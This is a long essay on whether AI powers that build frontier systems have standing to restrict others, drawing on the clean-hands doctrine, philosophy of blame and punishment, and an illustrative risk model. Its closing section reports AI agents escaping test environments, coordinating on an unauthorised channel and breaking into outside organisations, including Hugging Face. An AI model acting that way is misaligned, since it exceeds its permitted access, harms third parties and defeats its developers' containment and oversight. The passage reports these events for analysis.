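A judge who applies the maxim declines to help the claimant but does not rule that the defendant did nothing wrong. Larson had still committed perjury, and a prosecutor could have charged him even after Automotive lost. If Ruth asked a judge to stop Tom from watering his lawn, the judge might refuse because Ruth waters her own, but the town could still fine Tom. Similarly, if an AI power prevents a country from building frontier systems, the power's unclean hands do not show that the country's own project is safe or permissible.

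Ruth also differs from the AI powers in that she needs the judge's help, while American officials can refuse a chip licence without asking any court. The closest counterparts to the judge are those whose help the enforcer wants, such as allied governments that it asks to adopt the same export controls. The maxim might give them a reason to decline, but it would not oblige the United States to sell anybody a chip.

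### Why a court might refuse a sound claim

Judges usually say they apply the maxim to protect the integrity of the court. Herstein (2011), in *A Normative Theory of the Clean Hands Defense*, argues that this explains only part of what they do. Turning away a cheat can make courts more respectable and discourage cheating, but the refusal in *Precision* also left a perjurer's company free to sell its wrenches, which did little for the court's respectability.

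Herstein thinks the defence also reflects two principles that judges have overlooked. One is *tu quoque* ("you too"), the idea that wrongdoers are in no position to make claims on people guilty of similar or connected wrongs. A lawsuit is a kind of demand, and he argues that the claimant's own wrongdoing weakens that demand without making what the claimant says any less true. Philosophical accounts of standing treat hypocritical blame in much the same way. The other principle is retribution. The court refuses to help the claimant because of his own wrongdoing, in keeping with the idea that the punishment should fit the crime.

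Herstein can accept Butler's statement in *Keystone* that courts do not use the maxim as a punishment. It seems to contradict the second principle, but Butler was talking about wrongs unconnected with the case. A more serious difficulty is that the punishment is only roughly proportional to the wrong. A claimant loses whatever the claim was worth, so the same lie could cost one company a thousand dollars and another a million, while the defendant gains even if he behaved worse than the claimant.

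*Tu quoque* is the more useful principle for the AI powers. A third party can say that an enforcer's demand has no authority without also saying that the enforcer should suffer for making it. Retribution fits badly because it would also harm others. If allies punished American misconduct by refusing to help the United States stop a dangerous project, everyone the project endangered would suffer too.

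### Disputes between states

Lawyers have tried for almost a century to apply the maxim in international law. They usually start from *Diversion of Water from the Meuse*, a 1937 case before the Permanent Court of International Justice. The Netherlands complained that Belgium was using a lock to draw water from the river in breach of an 1863 treaty, although the Netherlands operated a similar lock itself. The court rejected the complaint. In a separate opinion, the American judge Manley Hudson appealed to equity, arguing that when two states have taken on the same obligation, a state that continually fails to perform it should not be able to take advantage of a similar failure by the other. He wanted tribunals to apply this idea very sparingly, and did not think a state had to prove perfect compliance before it could bring a case.

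Hudson's principle is narrower than the popular clean-hands objection because it applies only when both sides share an obligation. Belgium and the Netherlands had both signed the treaty, but the United States and the countries it denies chips have not promised each other to stop building frontier AI.

Judge Stephen Schwebel, also an American, went further in his dissent in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The majority of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which succeeded the earlier court, found that the United States had acted unlawfully by arming rebels against the Nicaraguan government and mining the country's harbours. Schwebel called Nicaragua's hands "odiously unclean" because it had intervened in El Salvador's civil war and because, in his view, its ministers had lied to the court about it. He would have dismissed its claims on both grounds, but his dissent did not affect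 the outcome.

Some members of the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, wanted a clean-hands clause in its rules on diplomatic protection, in which a state brings a claim on behalf of an injured citizen. In his *Sixth report on diplomatic protection* (2004), John Dugard told the Commission that the evidence for the doctrine was inconclusive and advised against the clause. States regularly raised the argument at the International Court of Justice, but the court had never upheld it. The older authority came mostly from nineteenth-century arbitrations over slave traders and ships that had breached neutrality. According to the jurist Jean Salmon, whom Dugard cites, even those arbitrators never refused to hear a claim if the respondent state had also broken international law. When he introduced the report, Dugard nevertheless said that nobody could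 deny the doctrine's importance.

Two of the cases he reviewed are especially close to the complaint against the AI powers. Germany and Mexico had sued the United States for prosecuting their citizens without telling those citizens that they could contact their consulates. The United States replied that neither country met this standard itself. In the German case, *LaGrand* (2001), it argued that, given the equality of the parties, the ICJ could not hold it to a rule that Germany did not seem to accept. The court found that the evidence did not show a German double standard, so it did not need to say what would follow from one. In the Mexican case, *Avena* (2004), the court said that even a proven failing on Mexico's part would not have made its claim inadmissible.

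Private investors can sue governments before arbitral tribunals, and the largest such case also tested the doctrine. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to the former majority shareholders of Yukos, an oil company the Russian state had broken up. Russia had argued that the shareholders' own illegal conduct barred their claims. The arbitrators found no general principle of law that would bar an investor for having unclean hands, but they reduced the damages by a quarter because the shareholders had contributed to their losses by abusing tax arrangements. Reducing damages addresses the problem of fit that Herstein's retributive principle faces, because a tribunal can adjust a sum of money to the size of the fault.

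The ICJ returned to the question when Iran complained that the United States had used laws and court orders to seize Iranian companies' property, partly to compensate victims of terrorism, in breach of a 1955 treaty of friendship. The United States answered that Iran sponsored terrorism. In *Certain Iranian Assets* (2019), the ICJ agreed to hear the case. It took no position on the clean-hands doctrine but left the United States free to raise it again as a defence to the substance of Iran's claims. The United States did so, and the ICJ (2023) rejected the defence in its final judgment. The court observed that it had never recognized the doctrine as customary law or as a general principle, and that the International Law Commission had left unclean hands off its list of circumstances, such as necessity, that can excuse an otherwise unlawful act. In any case, the court said, Iran's alleged support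 for terrorism was not closely enough connected with its claims under the treaty. It then found that the United States had breached several of its treaty obligations.

In *Resurrecting the Clean Hands Doctrine and Mapping its History at the ICJ*, Tulsyan (2023) thought the judges had revived the doctrine by examining the connection instead of dismissing the doctrine outright. Ten months later, the court ruled on Ukraine's claims that Russia had violated treaties on terrorist financing and racial discrimination. Russia objected that Ukraine had itself used heavy weapons against civilians. The ICJ (2024) answered that the doctrine "cannot be applied in an inter-State dispute" once the court has jurisdiction and the claim is admissible. One judge, whom Russia had appointed for the case, wrote in his opinion that the conditions for applying it were met (ICJ, 2024).

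Scholars disagree about how much this settles. Kowalczewska and Pauli (2024), in *Comments on the ICJ Judgment on Application of the International Convention*, read the judgment as dismissing the defence in disputes between states. Toh (2024), in *Did the ICJ Wash its Hands out of the Controversies*, replies that the judges gave almost no reasons and did not mention investment arbitration, where she thinks tribunals have been more receptive. She suggests that the doctrine makes up for an imbalance there, because investors can sue states but states can rarely sue investors. But the *Yukos* arbitrators were not receptive, so the difference is less clear than she implies. Castro (2025), in *Clarifying the clean hands doctrine under general international law*, still calls the doctrine's status controversial.

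The ICJ has never accepted the clean-hands rule and now rejects it as a defence on the merits between states, so on this record it is not established international law. The judges have a practical reason for their reluctance. Shrivastava and Lakra (2022), in *Strolling by the River Meuse*, complain that governments generally raise the argument to escape an accusation. If it worked, two states that had both broken a rule could each stop a court from examining the other, and the people they had harmed would get nothing.

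### Tests for a moral argument

A moral objection can be valid even if a court would reject it, but the cases suggest three questions to ask about it: whether the enforcer's misconduct is related to its demand, how serious the misconduct is, and how refusing the demand would affect people outside the dispute.

The objection is strong on relatedness if the enforcer says frontier AI is too dangerous to build, because its own companies are then doing what it forbids. That connection is much closer than the one between terrorism and Iran's treaty claims. The enforcer's record on trade or foreign wars would be irrelevant. The stricter 1963 wording is harder to satisfy, because the American hold over chips comes mainly from the strength of the country's suppliers, not from any wrong in building models. An enforcer would look more like Keystone if it used restrictions to extend its lead and then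 cited that lead as its qualification for setting everyone's rules.

It is more doubtful that building frontier systems is serious enough misconduct for the rule to apply. Equity does not require claimants to be blameless in everything, and the appeals court of 1963 considered how much the misconduct had actually harmed the defendant or the public. International lawyers generally use "unclean hands" to mean illegal conduct, and no treaty forbids a country to build frontier systems. But *Precision* shows that lawful conduct can be serious enough. Automotive lost because it believed that Larson's application was fraudulent and acted as if it didn't. Officials who sincerely believed that frontier AI could escape human control, but encouraged their own companies to build it, would be open to a similar charge, and their only defense would be a good reason for going ahead.

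Refusing to help a claimant who has behaved badly can protect or harm people outside the case. Refusing to enforce a dishonest patent leaves the public free to use the invention, but refusing to stop a dangerous AI project might expose the public to it. Suppose two factories are poisoning a river and one asks a court to stop the other. If the judge simply dismisses the claim, the town downstream goes on drinking the poisoned water. Judges also have a companion maxim, that whoever seeks equity must do equity, which lets them grant an order on condition that the claimant behaves fairly too. The allies of an AI power could similarly agree to help it enforce a limit only if it accepts the same limit at home.

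## From blame to force: the argument premise by premise

An AI power can coerce others without asking a court for help, so the clean-hands objection has to show more than that the enforcer may not scold or sue. It has to show that the enforcer may not coerce. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Enforcing a norm on others requires standing with respect to that norm.
2. A party that breaks a norm and does not mend its conduct lacks that standing.
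3. AI powers that build frontier systems break the norm they enforce, and are not mending their conduct.
4. So they lack the standing to enforce it.

The conclusion follows only if the AI powers break the same norm they enforce and "standing" means the same thing in the first and second premises. Philosophers who defend something like the second premise are mostly writing about standing to blame. Fritz and Miller, for instance, define blame as a belief that someone has done wrong or is bad in some way, joined to an attitude such as resentment or indignation, and argue that hypocrites lose the right to blame. An official can refuse an export licence without any such belief or attitude, so the claim that hypocrites also lose the right to enforce needs a separate argument.

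The second premise has good support when applied to blame. Snedegar's *Explaining Loss of Standing to Blame* defends a version of Todd's rule that critics must do better than the people they criticize. One violator may be better than another because she broke the norm less often, in fewer kinds of situation or under more pressure. An AI power that built frontier systems only because a rival was already building them might then keep some standing to blame that rival, but not to blame a country that has built none.

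Most third parties are in that last position. A country that cannot start a frontier project because it lacks chips has not broken any norm against building, so there is nothing yet to blame it for. The enforcer is trying to prevent such a project, so the first premise has to hold for prevention as well as for blame.

### Three cases

Suppose Ruth and Tom, the neighbours with the hoses, come out of a pub drunk, both meaning to drive home, and Ruth snatches Tom's keys. Tom can fairly ask who she is to stop him, and a lecture from her would be hard to bear. But people walking home along that road are safer with one fewer drunk driver, and nobody would tell Ruth to give the keys back, though she ought to give up her own as well.

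The case changes if the road is an empty track and the only danger is that the two of them will collide. If Ruth takes Tom's keys to have the track to herself, he has a real grievance, because she has used force against a danger she could have ended by walking. Many people who fear frontier AI think much of the danger comes from the race, in which each side cuts corners because the other is close behind. If they are right, and if an AI power could end the race by stopping, then a power that stops others instead is like Ruth on the track. Whether one side could end the race this way is disputed.

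A murderer is a harder test of the first premise. A man who killed someone last year and was never caught sees a stranger strangling a woman and pulls the attacker away. He has broken the norm he is enforcing and has done nothing to make amends. If enforcement required standing, he would have to walk on, and hardly anyone believes that. The attacker also seems to have no legitimate complaint at all, not even one that the emergency outweighs.

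Judith Jarvis Thomson's account of defensive force helps explain why. As the encyclopedia entry *Self Defense* describes it, she argued that someone may use force against a person who threatens his life because that person has no right to kill him. In her example, an entirely innocent person is falling towards the victim, and Thomson thought he could still kill her to save himself. Other philosophers find that too permissive, but if she is right, force can be permissible when there is nobody to blame. The permission to use force would then not depend on a right to blame, so losing that right need not remove it. Thomson's example concerns a victim defending himself, but the same reasoning seems to cover a rescuer who acts for him.

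The first premise looks more plausible for a magistrate who shoplifts and also sentences shoplifters. The theft is over by the time a shoplifter reaches her court. She condemns him in public, decides what he deserves and expects him to accept her decision.

Yet even here the hypocrite may keep her authority if she acts for other people. In *In Their Name*, Ray (2025) imagines Rowdy, whose party guests trespass on a neighbour's land and damage her fence. The community's elected representative, Spokesperson, suspends some of his privileges and demands that he make amends. Spokesperson cares little for the community's rules herself, and she encouraged him to hold the party and lent him the sound system. Ray thinks Rowdy cannot reply that she is just as bad, because he is answering to his neighbours and she is only doing the job they gave her. They may still decide that she is unfit for it. By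 the same reasoning, the public should remove the thieving magistrate, but her thefts do not entitle the shoplifter to ignore his sentence.

AI powers cannot easily use this defence. Ray distinguishes acting in people's name, which only their representative can do, from acting for their sake. When the United States denies chips to a foreign laboratory, it may be acting for the sake of everyone alive, but most of them never chose it to represent them. It can speak for Americans, but the laboratory does not answer to Americans in the way that Rowdy answers to his neighbours. The defence would be much stronger if countries that build no frontier systems had asked an AI power to enforce a limit for them, and if the states under the limit had agreed to answer to those countries.

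### What the enforcer might lose

The first premise conflates three things. An enforcer might have authority, meaning that others ought to comply because it has told them to. It might have permission to use force. And the people it acts against might have a duty not to resist. All three usually hold when a police officer makes a lawful arrest. But the murderer in the street has no authority over the attacker, even though he may use force against him and the attacker may not fight back.

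Hypocrisy weakens an enforcer's claim to be obeyed. Snedegar argues that a wrongdoer blamed by a hypocrite may dismiss her demand that he express remorse to her. A government could likewise refuse to apologize for its AI programme to a hypocritical enforcer. On Herstein's broader view of standing, it could also decline to treat a limit as binding merely because the enforcer had announced it. Snedegar limits his claim to hostile blame, and he allows that people who have lost the standing for that can often still criticize more mildly. A hypocritical enforcer could therefore still present its evidence of danger and ask others to consider it.

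When outsiders are in danger, the permission to use force depends instead on how likely and how grave the harm is, whether force would prevent it, whether something gentler would work, and whether the force would do less harm than it prevents. The enforcer's conduct can affect the answers, as it did when Ruth could have made the track safe by walking, but it is not a further condition. The woman whom the attacker is strangling has done nothing to lose her claim to help. If the rescuer's record removed his permission to act, she would suffer for a crime the rescuer committed.

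*Why Standing to Blame May be Lost but Authority to Hold Accountable Retained* (Lacey and Pickard, 2020) makes a similar point with the example of a boy looking after his younger sister. Their parent has told him to send her to her room if she misbehaves. He provokes her until she starts throwing things and overturning the furniture, then sends her to her room. If he also taunted her, she could fairly reply that he had made her do it. But he would be in even more trouble with the parent if he had let her wreck the house on the ground that he had lost his standing. Similarly, a country whose companies had supplied a dangerous AI project could not use that as an excuse for standing by. The boy also has authority from his parent, however, and Lacey and Pickard note that even this could fail if he were too young or the parent unfit. Nobody has given the AI powers a comparable role, so the case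 shows that they have a duty to prevent harm, but not that anyone must defer to them.

Whether the target may resist also depends mainly on the danger. The attacker had no right to go on strangling anyone, so he may not fight off the murderer who intervenes. A laboratory whose project is harmless may evade an embargo or resist by proportionate means, even if the enforcer has never built a frontier system itself. Often nobody knows how dangerous a project is, so governments have to decide whose judgement to trust. An enforcer that approves its own projects under the same uncertainty gives them a reason not to trust its judgement.

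### States that punish people they have wronged

Philosophers of criminal law have examined at length whether a state may coerce people after treating them unjustly. *Standing to Punish the Disadvantaged* (Yost 2022) begins with Nicole Jackson, a 14-year-old who escaped from a group home in Florida, broke into a house and fired a shotgun repeatedly at sheriff's deputies. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder. In the two years since she became a ward of the state, she had been in five group homes, a foster home and four mental hospitals, but had received only a month of the residential therapy that might have helped her. Florida spends less per person on mental health than any other state. Many people would think it wrong for Florida to punish her as severely as a child who had received good care.

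Antony Duff and Victor Tadros explain this through standing. Tadros, as Yost reports him, argues that governments know poverty makes crime more likely. A state that still keeps people poor shows the same disregard for victims that it condemns in poor offenders, so its condemnation is hypocritical. It has also helped to cause their crimes and should answer for them too. Duff puts more weight on membership. He thinks offenders answer to their political community, but that a community cannot properly call people to account, even for the gravest crimes, if it denies them a political voice, a fair chance to earn a living and equal respect.

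Tadros and Duff both think the state should generally still punish such offenders. Tadros thinks that punishing them adds to the injustice they have suffered, but that failing to punish them wrongs their victims, who are often poor too. Engen (2020), in *Punishing the Oppressed and the Standing to Blame*, treats this as a dilemma for every criminal justice system in an unjust state. Tadros would exempt disadvantaged people who commit victimless crimes. Duff would exempt them for acts that are wrong only because they are illegal, and wants the state to acknowledge publicly that its punishments are morally flawed.

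So two leading defenders of the view that an unjust state loses its standing to punish still allow it to coerce people to protect victims, which is strong evidence against the first premise as it stands. But third parties can use these exceptions to challenge some restrictions. Releasing a system that is likely to escape human control would be wrong regardless of regulation, but a quota on how many chips a country may import is more like a speed limit, because somebody has to choose the number. A country that had no part in choosing it has less reason to defer to it. And if a restriction protects only the enforcer's market share, ignoring it harms no potential victims.

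Yost thinks Duff and Tadros are inconsistent. If punishment is justified because it condemns the offender, a state that cannot properly condemn him has no justification for punishing him. If punishment is justified by deterrence, the state may punish him, but its standing hardly matters. A government that restricts AI only to prevent a disaster is relying on something like deterrence, so the objection does little to weaken its case. Third parties who attack its standing would do better to ask whether the restriction makes anyone safer.

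*Injustice and the right to punish* (Duus-Otterström and Kelly, 2019) discusses Stephen Garvey's proposal that an unjust state loses the right to punish people it has disadvantaged but keeps a right merely to coerce them. It may lock them up to keep the peace, as long as it does not intend to condemn them. Garvey compares the state's orders to those of a foreign occupying power. Duus-Otterström and Kelly doubt that the state's intention is enough, because the prisoner and the public will see the same prison either way. They suggest making the difference visible, for example through separate facilities, or through milder treatment and some compensation. They themselves think an unjust state may punish only acts that would be wrong even if they were legal, and only after minimally fair procedures.

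Garvey's comparison fits an AI power better than it fits a state dealing with its own citizens. Foreign countries never had a duty to obey Washington or Beijing, so neither government had that kind of authority to lose through hypocrisy. An AI power can still have permission to coerce, which depends on the danger it is averting. The conditions that Duus-Otterström and Kelly attach to punishment would make sense abroad too. An enforcer that met them would show its evidence, hear the other side before acting, use the mildest measure that works, and compensate countries for what they had to give up.

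Lacey and Pickard argue that criminal courts exist to regulate harmful conduct rather than to blame people, and that regulators can be hypocrites without losing their authority. In their example, a therapist who misuses drugs may challenge a client with the same problem to take responsibility, since that is her job, but it would be hypocritical of her to condemn him. A state can still lack the authority to regulate if it is badly undemocratic or unequal, and a legal system also needs jurisdiction over the people it addresses. An AI power would find these conditions harder to meet than clean hands. Even if the United States shut down every frontier laboratory at home, it would have no jurisdiction over a laboratory in Brazil.

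Poama points out in *Unjust States* that the whole debate assumes that the laws a state may enforce depend on its own standing. On that assumption, Switzerland might be entitled to enforce a limit on AI even if the United States were not. But few countries could enforce such a limit alone, so if only states with clean hands were entitled to, there might be nobody to do it.

### Which norm the enforcer breaks

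The third premise depends on the wording of the norm. Duff and Tadros faced the same difficulty with a burglar who grew up poor, because the state that kept him poor did not commit burglary. To find a norm that both the burglar and the state have broken, Duff and Tadros describe it broadly, as respect for other people's rights and interests. But Yost points out that rich embezzlers break that norm too, so the state would also lose its standing to condemn them. He counts Matt Matravers, who answered Duff in *Who's Still Standing?* (2006), among the critics who find the argument unclear about which value the state has betrayed.

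If the norm is that nobody builds frontier systems, an AI power that builds them plainly breaks it. The charge of hypocrisy then requires only one further fact, that the government is actually enforcing this norm. Present American policy, which still allows some chip sales to China, does not fit the norm. A norm worded this way suits a hypothetical regime in which the AI powers declared the technology too dangerous for anyone but kept building it.

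Suppose instead the norm is that nobody may build without verified safeguards. An AI power then complies if its own projects have those safeguards, which is a question of fact. "Verified" has to mean that someone independent has checked, since every developer can vouch for itself. Findings from the outside evaluators Amodei proposed would be some evidence if the evaluators could publish them and a bad finding had consequences. The norm also has to permit any builder that meets it. If a French laboratory met every requirement and the enforcer still denied it chips, the enforcer would be applying some other rule. An enforcer could also be safer than its rivals and still fall short of the standard, so comparing builders' safety is a separate question.

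A third version of the rule bars only newcomers from building. Countries and companies already at the frontier comply automatically, so they can enforce the rule without breaking it. Suppose the town had banned watering only for households that had never owned a hose. Ruth could then water every night and report Tom with a clear conscience, and Tom would have to object to the rule itself.

A rule against newcomers therefore avoids the charge of hypocrisy but needs a justification for its inequality. One justification might be that every additional builder adds to the risk of an accident or intensifies the race. That is a reason to limit the number of builders, but not a reason to choose the existing ones. The world could fill a fixed number of places by lottery or rotation, or have a single project owned by many countries. Incumbents can reply that they have experience and that removing them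 would be difficult and perhaps dangerous. These are serious considerations, but they have to be true of the incumbents in question, because starting early does not by itself make a company careful.

Governments can also move between these versions. An official might tell foreign audiences that the technology is too dangerous to build, which suggests a ban that covers everyone, and then, when accused of hypocrisy, say that only careless building is wrong. If critics ask to see the safeguards, he might say that the real aim is to stop proliferation. Each answer could be sincere by itself. But he has to judge his own side by the same norm he uses to justify coercing others.

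### When a company's project counts as the state's

The third premise is that AI powers build frontier systems, but in the United States private companies build most of them. If the companies' work is not the government's conduct, officials could say that the government has broken no rule.

International law partly supports them. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a company's act generally counts as the state's if the company was exercising governmental authority, if the state directed or controlled the act, or if the state later adopted it as its own. Funding alone is not enough, and in *Nicaragua v. United States* the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for everything the rebels did, even though it had financed, trained and equipped them. By this standard, a government that ordered a frontier model for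 its army and supervised the work would probably be responsible for building it, while one that bought access to a finished product would not.

Moral responsibility reaches further than this, and other kinds of government involvement fall somewhere in between. A grant helps pay for the work even if no official directs it. If officials have to license a model before its release, they share responsibility for the release, though not necessarily for the decision to train the model. Government protection can matter as much as funding, as with the American chip rules that put domestic buyers first.

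A government can also become responsible by leaving companies alone. Yost argues that the American state is complicit in white-collar crime because it punishes such crime lightly. Under federal workplace-safety law, even the worst violation that kills a worker carries a maximum sentence of six months. Don Blankenship, who ran the coal company Massey Energy, served a year for breaking mine safety laws after an explosion killed 29 miners. Tadros would say that leniency makes the state complicit only if the leniency is wrong in itself. Yost replies that it is, since financial crime costs Americans more than robbery, burglary, larceny, car theft and arson combined. A government that believes frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, has the power to restrain its own companies and does nothing is open to the same criticism. If it does not believe frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, it cannot use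 that risk as its reason for restraining foreigners.

A state that has neither built nor funded an AI model can still be accused of selective blame, like Ruth when she excused her friend. Yost reports that Kyle Fritz applies the idea to states that punish poor and minority offenders more harshly than others. An AI power that restrains foreign laboratories but indulges its own would be doing something similar. That unequal treatment is the government's own act, so officials cannot answer the complaint by pointing out that the companies are private.

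### Complaints that survive without the first premise

The first premise fails when force is the only way to protect people from a grave danger, because the enforcer's hypocrisy does not make the force wrong in that case. The hypocrisy still gives third parties a reason to reject the enforcer's condemnation and its claim to be obeyed, and it may be a reason to let someone else do the enforcing, if anyone else can. But critics of the AI powers usually have other complaints that do not depend on the premise.

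Complicity is Cohen's second ground for silencing an accuser. Ray thinks complicity makes it worse to blame someone without standing. Benjamin Ewing, whom Yost criticizes, thinks accomplices lose their standing only if they have wronged the person they criticize. Selling chips to a willing buyer would not normally wrong the buyer. Yost replies that treating the killer well does not make an accomplice to murder any less complicit. When it comes to enforcement, though, complicity can be a reason for the AI power to act, because someone who helped to cause a danger usually has a stronger duty than others to remove it. It is also a reason why that power should bear more of the burden.

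Third parties can object to an unfair burden even if the enforcer had no part in causing the danger. They give up medicines, profits and military security that frontier AI might have brought them, while the enforcer keeps its own systems and sells access to them. Even if a limit is necessary and only the United States can enforce it, a country that obeys might still have a right to a share of the benefits or some say in how long the limit lasts. The objection involves no charge of hypocrisy, and it applies in full to a rule against newcomers, which incumbents obey without effort.

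The remaining complaint is that the danger is a pretext, since officials who believed in it would not encourage their own companies to build frontier systems. The permission to use force depends on the danger, which third parties often cannot measure themselves, so they have to rely on the enforcer's account. They have much less reason to accept that account if the enforcer doesn't believe it.

Building frontier AI is evidence that a government's stated fear of AI is a pretext only to the extent that a sincere government would be less likely to build it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government that feared AI would still build it with probability 0.8, because it also feared its rivals, while one that was only pretending would build it with probability 0.95. An observer who began by thinking sincerity and pretence equally likely should then put the chance of sincerity at 0.8/(0.8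 + 0.95), or about 46 percent, which is only slightly below the 50 percent she started with. Now suppose the government also denies chips to a foreign laboratory that has passed every safety test, and that a sincere government would do this with probability 0.2 and a pretending one with probability 0.7. If this evidence is independent of the first, the chance of sincerity falls to about 19 percent. Critics who suspect a pretext therefore learn more from restrictions that make nobody safer than from the fact that the enforcer builds frontier AI.

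## The reply that the enforcers are safer custodians

An enforcer accused of hypocrisy can answer that its rule is only that nobody may build frontier systems unsafely. It claims that its own companies meet that standard while the ones it restricts do not. Similarly, a hospital pharmacist who keeps morphine in a locked cupboard is not a hypocrite for objecting to a man selling it from his car, because she has training and secure storage and he does not.

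The reply works if the enforcer is right about the facts. Fritz and Miller let a blamer treat herself differently when she has a justifiable reason and acts on it, and being much safer than everyone else is such a reason. The enforcer would also satisfy Todd's later rule that critics must do better than the people they criticize. But it is hard to find out whether the enforcer is safer and to decide whose judgment to trust.

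### Versions of the argument

One version of this reply is that democracies should lead in AI. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that whoever builds the most capable systems first will shape the rules for everybody, and that elected governments should do this rather than the Chinese Communist Party. It cites the party's use of AI for censorship and for surveillance in Xinjiang. Repression on that scale used to need many people willing to carry it out, and powerful AI might remove that need. The paper therefore asks for much the same restrictions on China as Amodei's September essay, and estimates that they could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months.

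Like the essay, the paper argues that a lead leaves time for safety work, and that governments in a close race will probably put off regulation for fear of falling behind. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers are less careful to begin with. By its count, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests of whether their models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also cites tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that used a common technique for getting round safeguards. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested.

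These figures come from a competitor and a US government agency, but they are specific enough for others to check. They mostly measure how easily a malicious user can get help from a model, and they are little evidence of whether a company can keep control of its own systems. The democratic argument is also limited, because it gives no reason to keep out democracies such as India, Brazil and France.

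A second version of the reply is based on the number of builders rather than their kind of government. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) describe an arrangement they call NPT+, after the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A small club of powers would keep the technology, agree on norms for using it and compensate everyone else, perhaps with access to finished models through an API. Fewer projects would mean fewer chances of a serious accident. The members could also monitor one another more easily, because there would be few suspects when somebody broke a norm. The case for such a club would be strongest if AI led to weapons with no defence against them, since even a handful of people might then cause mass destruction.

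Emery-Xu and colleagues think a club would be enough only if the danger levels off. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, one more warhead was worth little to either, and they could agree to limits. AI builders might similarly reach a point where a little more capability no longer justified the risk. If that point never comes, the club's members will keep cutting corners, and eventually one of them will cause a disaster.

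The third version would hand the most advanced work to one international body. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan, an American government proposal from 1946, recommended something similar for nuclear technology, but it failed. For AI, the body might control the supply of advanced chips so that nobody could build a transformative system without it. Inspectors would not have to work out whether each country's training runs were permitted, as they would under a treaty capping them, because countries would lack the equipment. But a state might capture the body, or the body might seize power for itself, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect countries of the Global South to hesitate before trusting it. As a crude safeguard, they suggest putting its data centres somewhere exposed, so that any major power could stop the work by force.

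The AI powers cannot use this third version to defend their own companies, since a real international monopoly would end American and Chinese national projects along with everyone else's. Emery-Xu and colleagues also mention that the United States and the European Union might pool their resources and gain a lead no one else could close. Beijing would probably see that as a Western monopoly rather than an international one. The researchers consider NPT+ the most feasible option but think it is too early to know which option would work best.

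### A worked example

The claim that fewer builders means less risk seems to favour whoever is doing the enforcing. A simple calculation shows why it does not. Suppose there are twelve frontier projects, two run by enforcers and ten run by others. Each has a fixed chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, and the chances are independent, so that trouble in one project makes trouble in another neither more nor less likely. If the yearly chance is *p* for each enforcer and *q* for each of the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

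1 − (1 − *p*)² × (1 − *q*)¹⁰

The table gives the result for two sets of invented numbers.

| Yearly risk per project | All twelve build | Only the two enforcers build | Only the other ten build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcers 2%, others 0.2% | 5.9% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Enforcers 0.5%, others 2% | 19.1% | 1.0% | 18.3% |

With the first set, excluding the ten other projects cuts the yearly risk from 5.9 to 4.0 percent, so the enforcers could truthfully claim to have made the world safer. But each enforcer is ten times as dangerous as each project it suppresses, and the risk would fall further, to 2.0 percent, if the two enforcers stopped and the ten carried on. With the second set, exclusion cuts the risk from 19.1 to 1.0 percent, while stopping the enforcers would barely lower it. The safer-custodian reply is true only in the second case. In this model, removing any builder lowers the total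 risk, so the fact that an enforcer's restrictions reduce risk does not show that the enforcer deserves to remain.

The model leaves out two effects that would strengthen the enforcers' case. A small project's risk may be 0.2 percent only because the project is small. If nobody restricted it, it might grow, and its risk would grow with it. Exclusion could also lead the enforcers to slow down, because they would have fewer competitors. If that cut their risk from 2 percent to 1 percent each, the total in the first case would drop to about 2.0 percent.

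Exclusion might instead encourage the two enforcers to race each other for a bigger prize. If that raised their risk from 2 to 3 percent each, the total yearly risk would return to 5.9 percent, and ten countries would have given up their projects without making anyone safer. Restrictions that countries could evade might be worse still. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a state short of computing power and afraid for its security may skimp on safety to keep up. If the enforcers stayed at 2 percent each but the ten projects continued in secret at 0.5 percent each, the yearly risk would be 8.7 percent, compared with 5.9 percent before the restrictions.

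Yearly risks also accumulate. A 4.0 percent risk each year amounts to about a one-in-three chance of catastrophe within a decade, and even 1.0 percent amounts to nearly one in ten. Two custodians with the first set of numbers would be dangerous even if no one else were building frontier systems.

### The record of 2026

Nobody knows the real values of *p* and *q*, but the summer of 2026 provided some evidence about *p*. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when some of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reconstructs what the company knew in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence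 that its agents were responsible, and it admitted this publicly a day later. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised channel, and some 700 of them had joined the attack.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) explained that, to measure the models' full hacking ability, it had left off the safeguards it uses in public products. Their absence makes the agents' behaviour less surprising, but it hardly helps the case for OpenAI as a custodian, because frontier developers have to test dangerous abilities and need to be able to contain a model while they do it.

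Anthropic, the company making the democratic argument, had failures of its own. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, dates the break-ins to between April and July and attributes them to badly configured test environments. Two of the three organisations had not noticed, according to the headline of Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026).

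Custodians also have to keep unauthorized users away from their models. In April, Jungco (2026) reported in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* that outsiders had apparently got into Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, days after Anthropic released it to a few chosen partners. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating the report but did not confirm the access. If the report was right, Anthropic's control over the model's release and its limits on who could use it did not keep unauthorized users out for long.

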